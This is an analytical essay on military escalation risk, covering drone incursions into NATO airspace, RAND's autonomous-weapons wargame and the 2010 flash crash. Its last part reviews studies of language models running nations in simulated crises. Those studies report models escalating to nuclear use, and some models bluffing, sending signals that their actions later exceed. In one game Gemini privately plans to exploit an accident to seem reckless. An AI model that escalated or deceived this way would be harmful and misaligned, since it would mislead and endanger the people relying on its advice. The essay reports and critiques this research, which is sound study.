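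### Drone incursions into NATO airspace

Russia's war against Ukraine is a partial test. Russian drones have been crashing on Romania's side of the Danube since 2023, during attacks on Ukrainian ports across the river. For years NATO countries mostly held their fire. They worried that shooting a drone down would do more damage on the ground than letting it leave or crash, and that Russia would treat them as parties to the war, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* (2026).

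In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and allied jets shot down four of them, the first time they had done so. The same month, three crewed Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace. NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat, Dizikes reports. This fits the idea that governments fire more readily when there is no crew to kill. But a defender can also warn the pilot of a crewed jet and escort him out. An attack drone will probably not respond to a warning and may be about to explode.

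Drone incursions became frequent in 2026, with Romania alone recording more than 40 in the first half of the year. On 29 May a Russian drone hit a residential building in the city of Galati and injured two people, after which the Romanian government took a harder line. A Romanian F-16 shot down a drone on 24 July, and jets destroyed three more over the following weeks. *Spanish F-18 shoots down suspected Russian drone over Romania* (Tastan Sevinc, 2026) reports that Spanish F-18s shot down one of these over an unpopulated area. Removing the crew protects only the sender's people, and casualties where a drone lands can still produce a stronger response.

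Press accounts of these shootdowns mention no Russian military retaliation. That is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's findings, but it is weak evidence for them. The Shahed-type drones involved cost around $35,000 and are built to destroy themselves, so Russia lost nothing it had expected to get back. One of the drones, which a Romanian F-16 shot down over Estonia on 19 May, was probably Ukrainian and heading for a target in Russia, Estonia's defence minister said in Associated Press' *Romanian jet shoots down what’s believed to have been a Ukrainian drone* (2026). Ukraine depends on NATO's help, so it had a strong reason not to retaliate.

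It is also hard to say how much of the increase comes from moral hazard. Western officials suspect that Russia sent some of the drones deliberately, but others had probably gone off course or been damaged by Ukrainian defences. Russian jamming has diverted Ukrainian drones into the Baltic states and Finland. These strays, by-products of a large drone war, show that uncrewed weapons can make border incidents common, but not that anyone chose to cause one because no crew was at risk.

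The absence of a wider war so far is only weak evidence that the risk of escalation is low. If each of 40 incursions had carried the 2.5 per cent risk from the example above, the expected number of escalations would have been one, but the chance of none would still have been 36 per cent. Forty incidents without an escalation cannot rule out, at the usual 95 per cent level, a risk as high as 7 per cent each. The true risk from a drone that crashes in an empty field is surely much lower, but the record is too short to establish that.

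Separate incidents also change policy together, an effect that is missed by adding up their individual risks. By RAND's definition, NATO's decision to start shooting may itself have been a small escalation. Romania and Lithuania have passed laws allowing their forces to shoot down intruding drones in peacetime, and NATO members have pledged $40 billion over five years for defences against drones. Poland went further and asked its allies to consider destroying Russian missiles over Ukraine if they were heading for NATO territory, which would have extended NATO's defences into a war zone. Világgazdaság's *A NATO hátraparancsolta Donald Tuskot, nem fogja lelőni az orosz rakétákat* (2026) reported that NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said in early December 2026 that there was no consensus for this. Dozens of intrusions made the proposal a serious subject of discussion, though a single stray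 drone would hardly have led Poland to make it.

The Polish request followed an incident on 20 November 2026, when three objects came down in south-eastern Poland during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Officials first thought that one was a drone, but all three were Kh-101 cruise missiles, according to RMF24's *Rutte*. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, called the incident a deliberate provocation, while Rutte said that the authorities still had to establish whether Russia had intended it. Because there was no pilot to question, they had to infer intent from the wreckage and flight paths.

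NATO held Russia fully responsible and sent a surveillance aircraft to Poland. But Poland did not ask for formal consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, as it had after the drones of September 2025. A British newspaper analyst cited by RMF24 thought consultations might have exposed divisions within the alliance. If so, alliance politics influenced the response more than the type of weapon.

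People still decided whether to fire. NATO had allowed the pilot of a Swedish Gripen fighter to shoot at one of the missiles once he had identified it. In very bad weather he could not identify it by eye or with the aircraft's sensors, and he held his fire, according to Proto Thema's *Επικίνδυνη κλιμάκωση*. Nine days earlier, NATO pilots over Lithuania had waited to fire at a drone because it was above a built-up area near Kaunas. They then tried twice to shoot it down and failed, and fragments of a missile that had missed fell in another district, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026).

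One of the missiles in Poland crashed about 62 kilometres from the Ukrainian border, a distance it would have covered in less than five minutes at 800 kilometres an hour. Poland now wants its allies to simplify and speed up interception, according to UA.News' *An “Air Shield” for Warsaw* (2026). Faster procedures would give pilots a better chance of stopping a missile but could leave less time to confirm that the target is a missile.

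## RAND's wargame: crewed forces as signals and escalation at machine speed

A pilot with little time to identify a target can still hold his fire, as the Swedish Gripen pilot did over Poland. If machines on both sides make that choice, each side's weapons react to the other's. The research institute RAND built a wargame around such a crisis and published it in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Yuna Huh Wong, its first author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

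### How the game unfolded

In the scenario, China has become the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All four have AI and autonomous weapons. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's summary of the moves, the Americans and Japanese left most decisions to humans but relied mainly on uncrewed weapons. China left many decisions to AI but still had crews aboard its ships and submarines, because it had been slow to modernise them.

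| Move | What followed |
|---|---|
| China declares that it will impose its will on the region | A US cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system, with little effect because the carrier is not very modern |
| Japan and the United States hold exercises around the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy | China watches |
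| On its AI's instructions, China sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | The Americans see no point in the move, and the blockade fails |
| China begins unrestricted submarine operations and sinks an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship | Japan and the United States send anti-submarine forces |
| China shoots down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft | Japan and the United States sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths |
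| China launches a full-scale missile attack on the fleets near the Senkakus | The fleets suffer damage and casualties and withdraw, and China declares victory |

The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

Wong's team had speculated before the game that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. The Chinese submarine campaign began roughly that way, since the first ship and the first aircraft it destroyed were uncrewed. Wong said that "the first time humans were killed, that really raised the temperature."

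China may have thought attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. If so, the escalation was inadvertent. The officers in Lin-Greenberg's wargames reacted mildly to losing a drone, but they had lost only a single reconnaissance aircraft. Japan depends on imported food and fuel, so it could hardly ignore a submarine campaign against its shipping just because the first ship sunk had no crew.

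The wargame's sequence of moves only weakly supports RAND's finding that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The Americans had time to puzzle over the blockade, and people made most of the decisions on the side that sank the submarine. Speed may have mattered more within single moves, such as the missile attack on the fleets. Between moves, the bigger problem seems to have been that China's AI ordered something its opponents could not interpret.

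RAND's explanation of the outcome is that having people decide and machines do most of the fighting is safer than the reverse, because someone can stop a bad decision, fewer people are likely to die from it, and losing machines is less painful. The American and Japanese side used this safer arrangement, but it also made them more cautious, which left China to choose when to escalate. A government that saw this as a disadvantage might delegate more to machines.

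### How much one game can prove

RAND's team played out one crisis, and it escalated. A single result is compatible with a true escalation rate from 5 to 100 per cent, by the method used earlier for Petrov's false alarm. The team played no matching game with ordinary crewed forces, so nobody can tell whether the crisis would have escalated without autonomous weapons. China also differed from its opponents in at least three ways: it relied on AI for decisions, it had people aboard its ships, and it was the side trying to change the situation. Any of these could explain why it escalated.

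RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends wargames on further scenarios. A game like this is better for discovering possibilities than for estimating how likely they are. According to a discussion of wargames in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, part of the value of a game played only once or twice lies in how the players reach their decisions. Wong quotes Schelling's remark that people, however intelligent, cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. A planner listing the dangers of military AI would probably think of a machine firing by mistake, but might well not think of a blockade so odd that the other side couldn't tell what it was for.

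### People as signals

RAND also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Both findings could be true if enemies and allies look for different things. An enemy wants to know whether a country will really fight, while an ally may care more about whether the forces it receives could stop an attack.

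The game offers mixed evidence on the first finding. The crew aboard the Chinese submarine did not deter Japan and the United States from sinking it, but their deaths did lead China to retaliate. Tripwire forces pose the same problem. For them to work, deaths among the troops must make their government fight, and the attacker must expect this and stay away, but either can happen without the other.

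Governments have long believed in the first part. A few years before the First World War, the French general Ferdinand Foch reportedly told a British officer that France needed only one British soldier, and would make sure he was killed. Sacks cites Glenn Snyder's Cold War image of the same idea, a "plate-glass window" of troops that an attacker must shatter. Lin-Greenberg's wargames provide some experimental support, but his teams were choosing a limited response to a shootdown, not deciding whether to enter a war. In *The Tripwire Effect*, Musgrave and Ward (2023) tested the idea with survey experiments on the American public and found at most weak support for it.

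Deaths can also lead a government to decide that a mission isn't worth more casualties and withdraw. In October 1983 a truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 American service members, and in early 1984 President Ronald Reagan withdrew the marines from the city. The marines were there as peacekeepers, so they are an imperfect comparison for troops stationed to deter an invasion.

The second part, deterrence itself, looks weaker still. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), Reiter and Poast argue that a small force often fails to deter because it cannot stop a quick seizure of territory. The defender must then either accept the loss or fight a costly war to reverse it, and an attacker may gamble that the defender will accept it. In 1982 Britain had fewer than a hundred marines on the Falkland Islands. They did not deter Argentina, which invaded with orders to avoid killing them. None of the marines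 died, but Britain still sent a fleet to retake the islands, so it did not need their deaths as a reason to fight.

West Berlin is the usual example of troops successfully deterring an attack, since American troops stayed there until after the Cold War and the Soviet Union never attacked. But successful deterrence is hard to study because it leaves no attack to examine, and the Soviet Union also faced American nuclear weapons, so nobody can say how much the troops added.

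On this evidence, the deterrent value lost by leaving troops out of a garrison is doubtful. The government that sent an uncrewed garrison could more easily ignore its destruction, but if the garrison could hold a port or a beach for a week, it would prevent a quick seizure better than a small tripwire force would.

### Choosing between crewed and uncrewed bombers

Military officers seem to believe that sending people conveys resolve. Lin-Greenberg ran an exercise, which he left out of his paper on the shootdown games, in which participants planned a show of force after a rogue state had launched an intercontinental missile. They could send a B-2 bomber or an imaginary uncrewed version with similar abilities. According to Military Times, some chose the crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game", and many teams asked to send both. Lin-Greenberg attributed this to the crewed bomber signalling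 resolve and the uncrewed one signalling capability.

A calculation with invented figures shows how a crew could strengthen a signal of resolve. Suppose an opponent thinks a government is equally likely to be resolute or bluffing. A resolute government would send a crewed bomber with probability 0.8, and a bluffing one, more worried about losing the crew, with probability 0.4. Seeing the crewed bomber should then raise the opponent's estimate that the government is resolute from 50 to 67 per cent (0.8/1.2). If the probabilities for an uncrewed bomber were 0.8 and 0.7, seeing one would raise the estimate only to 53 per cent (0.8/1.5). The crew strengthens the signal only because the risk of losing it makes a bluffer hesitate. On a flight that stays far from enemy defences, that risk is small, so crewed and uncrewed bombers convey nearly the same thing.

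Military Times does not report how many teams chose each aircraft. More importantly, nobody played the government that was supposed to receive the signal, so the exercise shows what American officers meant to convey but not what an opponent would have understood. Lin-Greenberg mentions meeting a retired senior Chinese officer who talked about crewed aircraft and drones much as American officers do, which is encouraging but only one conversation.

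### Autonomy settings as signals

The players in RAND's game also showed resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their weapons. The exercise around the Senkakus, with the ships' missile defences on full autonomy, looks like an example. China responded only by watching the exercise.

The signal may have failed, or it may have worked and led China to apply pressure elsewhere, since its next move was against a port. Missile defence was also a poor way to show resolve. It fires at incoming missiles, so setting it to automatic reveals little about whether its owner would attack first. Sacks, however, argues that showing a new autonomous weapon in a large exercise may deter China more than hiding it, because Chinese observers would infer that the United States had others it had not shown.

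Deterrence also requires reassurance. An opponent must be confident that it won't be attacked if it backs down. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that autonomy can make a threat more credible while undermining this assurance, because the opponent may doubt that anyone can still call the weapons off. In the autonomous blockade described earlier, a captain who doubts that the weapons will recognise a retreat may prefer to shoot first rather than turn his ship around.

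In a later game about a crisis over Taiwan, held at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, every group of players kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes playing one of the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission. A naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region. The system was 95 per cent accurate in tests but had never been in combat. Keating's group switched it on but required a human order before it fired.

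In the game's script, the system then malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing several people. The United States moved towards an alliance with Taiwan, which brought it close to war with China. Because the malfunction was scripted, it isn't evidence of how often real systems would fail, but it does show a weakness in using software settings as signals, which is that a cautious setting is as hard to see from outside as an aggressive one. After the ship was hit, the Americans had no way of knowing that the Chinese leadership had chosen to keep control.

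### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

"Flash war" is a common name for a war that automated weapons could start too quickly for anyone to stop. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs on American markets reacted to each other and prices collapsed within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructs the events.

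The crash began with futures contracts whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

At first, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. Around 2:41 they began selling them again, and the price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes. They also traded contracts rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster.

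By 2:45 there were almost no buyers left. At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

The trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had shut down automatically because of the extreme prices, and with so few buyers left, some shares sold for a cent. Keating notes that the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 per cent within minutes and recovered in less than an hour. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at the most absurd prices.

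The selling program did what its owners had told it to do, and as far as is known, so did most of the others, so the crash resembles inadvertent escalation more than accidental escalation. A human trader may have made it worse. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty, but experts disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. An enemy could similarly try to provoke automated weapons with a feint.

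### Speed and the response rule

The crash combined fast reactions with rules that made each reaction encourage the next. It is worth separating the two, because only the second makes a spiral grow. Suppose that two forces take turns, and each response is $r$ times as large as the previous one. After $n$ responses, an initial act of size $S_0$ has grown or shrunk to

$$S_n = S_0\,r^n$$

With a response every ten seconds, there are 60 responses in ten minutes. If $r$ is 1.2, the last response is about 56,000 times as large as the first act. If $r$ is 0.8, the last response is less than 1/600,000 the size of the first act, and all the acts by both sides add up to about five times the first.

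Slowing the exchange does not change whether it grows or dies out. With a response every hour instead of every ten seconds, the 56,000-fold growth takes two and a half days. That gives leaders time to notice and change the rule, but the spiral continues if they keep it. With $r$ at 0.8, the exchange dies out even at machine speed.

The risk of escalation therefore depends partly on what a weapon shoots at. A Phalanx gun that destroys an incoming missile gives the enemy no new attack to answer, so the exchange can stop there. A weapon that instead strikes the ship that launched the missile may also react within seconds, but it is likely to contribute to a spiral of retaliation because it gives the enemy a loss to avenge.

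If the two sides respond at different ratios, the product of those ratios determines whether the exchange grows or dies out, as it did in Richardson's model. If one side answers every act with 1.4 times as much force and the other with 0.6 times, each full round is 0.84 times the size of the previous one ($1.4 \times 0.6$), so the exchange dies out even though the first side always escalates.

This supports a conclusion from another wargame, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the game was set in a South China Sea crisis six years in the future, in which the United States and China both had large fleets of uncrewed submarines, surface vessels and aircraft. The participants concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its uncrewed vehicles even if China refused or broke them. Tom Shugart of CNAS, a retired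 submarine commander who convened the game, thinks the United States would give up little by doing so, because it would probably program its vehicles that way anyway.

One side's restraint has limits, however. If China's ratio were 2, the American ratio would have to be below 0.5, and in a real battle a side that answers each attack with less than half as much force may lose.

### How far the comparison with markets holds

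Real forces cannot grow their attacks 56,000-fold, because they would run out of weapons, but they may not run out soon enough to prevent a major battle. If each side has 500 missiles, the first attack uses one, and each response is 1.2 times the size of the last, then one side runs out in under five minutes. By that time, the two sides have fired more than 900 missiles.

Weapons also take time to arrive. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour needs 15 minutes to cover 200 kilometres. If each side waits to see what the other's missiles hit, 60 responses take 15 hours. If their machines instead respond as soon as they detect a launch, travel time hardly slows the exchange. Even waiting for impact adds little delay between uncrewed boats and aircraft a few kilometres apart.

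Some autonomous weapons are slow. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) describes a two-day wargame on the use of long-range submarine drones in a conflict over Taiwan. The report concluded that the drones would be useful in large numbers but not decisive, and that they were vulnerable in the shallow waters of the Taiwan Strait. They are much slower than aerial drones, so they are unlikely to cause a flash war. But their communications are limited, so leaders who changed their minds might have hours to stop an attack but no way to reach the drones.

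The market had two further protections that war lacks. First, when prices fall far enough, someone can usually make money by buying, which tends to push them up again. In war, weakness doesn't correct itself this way and may invite another attack. Second, exchanges could suspend trading for everyone at once and cancel the worst trades afterwards. Rival states share no authority that can make both hold their fire, and the sinking of a ship can't be reversed.

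The comparison helps show how programs that work as intended can produce a result nobody wanted, but it is little help in judging how likely this is between armed forces. The differences in munitions and distance make a long-range flash war less plausible, but the lack of a shared pause makes a short-range one harder to stop.

### Altmann and Sauer's case, and the replies

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer imagine a severe crisis in which two fleets of autonomous weapons operate close together. A missile would cross the gap so quickly that a side that waited for a person to confirm an attack could lose its weapons before using them. Each side therefore has reason to let its weapons respond immediately.

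Neither side can test how its software would interact with the enemy's, because neither will share its own. A small event could then set off an exchange before people could intervene. One of Altmann and Sauer's examples is a sensor mistaking sunlight for a rocket flame. Sunlight also caused Petrov's false alarm, but he had several minutes to doubt it.

In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, Laird (2020), who contributed to the RAND report, extends the argument to decisions that people still make. Laird expects leaders who face autonomous weapons to fear a sudden and devastating attack, and so feel pressure to strike first. In a war already under way, the fear of losing at machine speed could push a weaker state towards nuclear weapons.

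*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that nobody has properly tested such claims. It adds that AI may also make crises safer by giving leaders better information, and that senior leaders are unlikely to leave all decisions to an algorithm. Wars are rare, so a system trained on past events should also assign a low probability to a sudden outbreak of war.

CSIS tried to test the effect of AI in 2023 with two exercises for 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. The players had to defend an ally against a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly split them into two groups, only one of which knew how advanced the rival's AI was. In the first round, the groups' responses did not differ significantly, and over 60 per cent of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures.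 Players who did not know how advanced the rival's AI was showed more interest in diplomatic contacts.

This is weaker evidence against a flash war than it may seem. Each group had about 15 people, so a difference of 30 percentage points in how many made a given choice would usually not have been statistically significant. The organisers also varied what people knew about a rival's AI, not whether machines decided when to fire. They scripted the rival to escalate whatever the players did, so the exercise could not show whether the players' choices would have started or stopped a spiral.

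Another reply is that armed forces value control too much to give it up in a crisis. Keating quotes Horowitz making this argument, and the Hoover players' choices are consistent with it. The same caution exists in China, although RAND's game gave China the opposite role. In *AI and the future of sea power*, Hu writes that human operators cannot give autonomous naval platforms full freedom to carry out offensive missions, because of the risk of unintended escalation.

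This addresses the fear that leaders will hand a whole war to machines, but it doesn't fully address Altmann and Sauer's concern. Their scenario only requires local forces to let weapons defend themselves, which the operators of Phalanx and Patriot can already do. RAND's players did the same with their missile defences. The outcome depends on whether self-defence is limited to stopping an incoming weapon or includes attacking the platform that fired it.

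A conflict can also escalate suddenly without machines reacting to each other. Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute gave Keating an example in which the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile, but the launch fails. An AI system managing the battle reassigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This may be the best military choice, but it could leave China seconds instead of minutes to work out whether it is under nuclear attack. A person who approved the change might see only that the submarine could hit the target.

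A force can reduce the danger of a spiral by building in its own pause, for example by requiring a human order before its weapons fire more than a set number of shots. The pause in 2010 was automatic and lasted only five seconds, so such a limit need not depend on a person reacting in time. But a force that pauses alone is still under attack. Laird warns that autonomous weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might respond to an opponent's restraint by pressing the attack. The enemy could program its weapons to pause in response, but the side that paused first would have no way to check that the enemy had done so.

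## Language models in the commander's seat

An engineer can look up how a Phalanx gun will respond to an incoming missile, because people wrote its rules. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text, has no such rules, so researchers have to test how it responds to an attack by putting it in a simulated crisis. In most of these experiments, the model makes decisions for a whole country. Armed forces mainly use models to analyse information and suggest options, so applying the results to real military use takes some care.

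### The 2024 experiments

Long before language models existed, the US military tried replacing human players in wargames with computer models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) notes that play became more "rational" but nuclear use also rose.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight invented nations, each with its own history and aims. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation picked from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. One model played all eight nations in each game. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, from three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 games. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes this design and reuses it.

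All five models escalated early on, and none had reversed this by the end. They also built up arms against each other, and their escalation followed no predictable pattern. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. This suggests that RLHF restrains models, but only one of the five models lacked it.

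Rivera's game had no human players, so it could not show whether models escalate more than experts would. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison. The first version of their study had 107 national security experts, and the later version has 214, who played in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a crisis near Taiwan, where many small Chinese militia vessels faced an American carrier group. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned what to do after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

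GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams playing the same game, 80 times per set-up. The game had 21 possible actions over its two moves. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of them, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. These counts treat every action as equally important. Although GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, it was more likely than the two newer models to fire on the Chinese vessels. But all three models chose to hold fire until fired upon more often than the experts did, so the results do not show that models are more aggressive overall.

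The models also responded oddly to instructions. The president's briefing listed three priorities in order: protecting American service members, limiting damage to the carrier group and avoiding escalation. When Lamparth and colleagues added these priorities to the models' instructions, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels more often, and the other two models held fire less often. Perhaps the models gave most weight to the first priority, as a person might. All the human teams had the priorities, so the study doesn't show how people would have played without them.

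Giving the simulated players different personalities made no significant difference, even when they were described as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. The players hardly ever argued with each other, so a commander who asked one of these models to act out a debate between hawks and doves in an enemy government would have heard very little disagreement.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set three newer models against each other in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). They were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One side had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

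Each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (its signal) and separately chose what to do (its action). The 30 options ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at once, and neither saw the other's signal or action until the turn ended.

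Payne could measure bluffing because the game separated signals from actions. GPT-5.2's actions roughly matched its signals 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. At low levels of escalation, 84 per cent of Claude's actions matched. But in 70 per cent of the cases where it chose anything from a nuclear demonstration to a limited nuclear strike, it went further than it had signalled. Players could send any signal without penalty, so an opponent could judge a signal only by the sender's past behaviour.

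Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything stronger, there was a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation, that the program would move that action one to three steps up the list. Only the side that had the accident knew that it was one. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games, but that figure reflects Payne's settings and is no guide to how often real forces malfunction. The models could have told the other side about an accident, but they sometimes tried to exploit it instead. In one game, Gemini proposed in its private notes to use the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given it.

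### What the 95 per cent refers to

Payne's paper reports that both sides used nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and that at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, also in 95 per cent. Reports of the results differ on which finding they attach the figure to. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses it for signalling in the title, then quotes Payne using it for tactical nuclear use. Tom's Hardware's *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of AI war games* uses it for tactical nuclear use.

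| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | At least one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Strategic nuclear threat | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% | three instances |

Even the figure for tactical use is probably too high. Payne gave each option a number and counted everything from 450 upwards as tactical use, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats against cities, which a model could make before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. According to Payne, this happened three times. If it happened in three separate games with no nuclear use, the share of games with actual use was 17 out of 21, or 81 per cent. Accidents may also have pushed some actions past the 450 threshold.

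Accidents explain most of the last row. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but the accident rule twice raised its lower choice to that level. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, objects that Payne still describes GPT as having "proved willing" to go that far. It also points out that both games ended immediately, so neither model had a chance to contain the damage.

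Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but in Payne's paper this figure includes responses to signalling alone. For actions at the tactical level or above, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (4 out of 28) in another.

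No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, withdrawing or surrendering. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but the rules of the game explain much of it. Each turn, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted for much more once either side had crossed the threshold for tactical use. The models could see who had gained ground after each turn. The rules offered no reward for a settlement, so a player who made concessions was usually helping the other side win.

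### GPT-5.2 under deadlines

In nine of the games, the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns at most. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when whoever held more territory won. The median of the highest escalation level GPT-5.2 reached in each game was 175 in the open-ended games and 900 in those with a deadline. These numbers are labels and don't measure the amount of force. At 175, a country moves tactical nuclear weapons forward. No option is numbered 900, which is halfway between threatening to destroy major cities (850) and giving a final warning before doing so (950).

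The paper gives a range for each pair of deadline games, from which the eight peaks appear to be 450, 725, 725, 850, 950, 950, 1000 and 1000, with a median of 900. Both 1000s came from accidents, after GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 in one game and 950 in the other. Using those choices instead lowers the median to about 788, so the accidents explain only a small part of the jump.

GPT-5.2 explained in its notes that it had no later turn in which to recover. In one game, a race for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". It used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. Against other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Leaders who must launch on warning or lose their missiles face similar pressure.

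The games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, the enemy might launch a nuclear attack within hours and only decisive nuclear action could succeed. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. GPT-5.2's average action level rose from 78 to 200 in these games, while the other two models' barely changed (Claude's from 187 to 198, Gemini's from 183 to 180). Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline. This suggests that the deadline itself caused the change, but playing every scenario both with and without a deadline would be a much better test.

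Payne suspects that RLHF made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but did not rule escalation out. Outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have judged it the most cautious of the three models.

### One decision at a time

Asking models a single question avoids some of the problems with Payne's scoring. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios. About half describe crises that could escalate, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences about the danger that country faced. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 responses.

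In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of responses that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 per cent of each model's responses, and Claude made none.

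This looks incompatible with Payne's 95 per cent, but part of the gap comes from counting responses in one study and whole games in the other. If each decision has a probability $p$ of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one such choice in $n$ independent decisions is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Payne's games averaged 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap may come from the scoring, the deadlines and an opponent that was also escalating.

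The share of nuclear recommendations depended more on the country being advised than on the added sentences. Averaged across models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Adding that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share significantly for only three models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences between countries bias, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. They also had no human experts answer the questions, so the results don't show whether 10 per cent or 31 per cent is too high.

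A model's behavior on one subject did not reliably predict its behavior on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The fixed answer options may have exaggerated such refusals. When the researchers repeated some arms-control questions with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

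### Reducing escalation with settings and instructions

Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They reran Rivera's calm scenario with a small model, Mistral 7B, and changed either its instructions or its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is. They scored each action from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack.

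| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh risks and aims before acting | 28% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate before acting | 57% |

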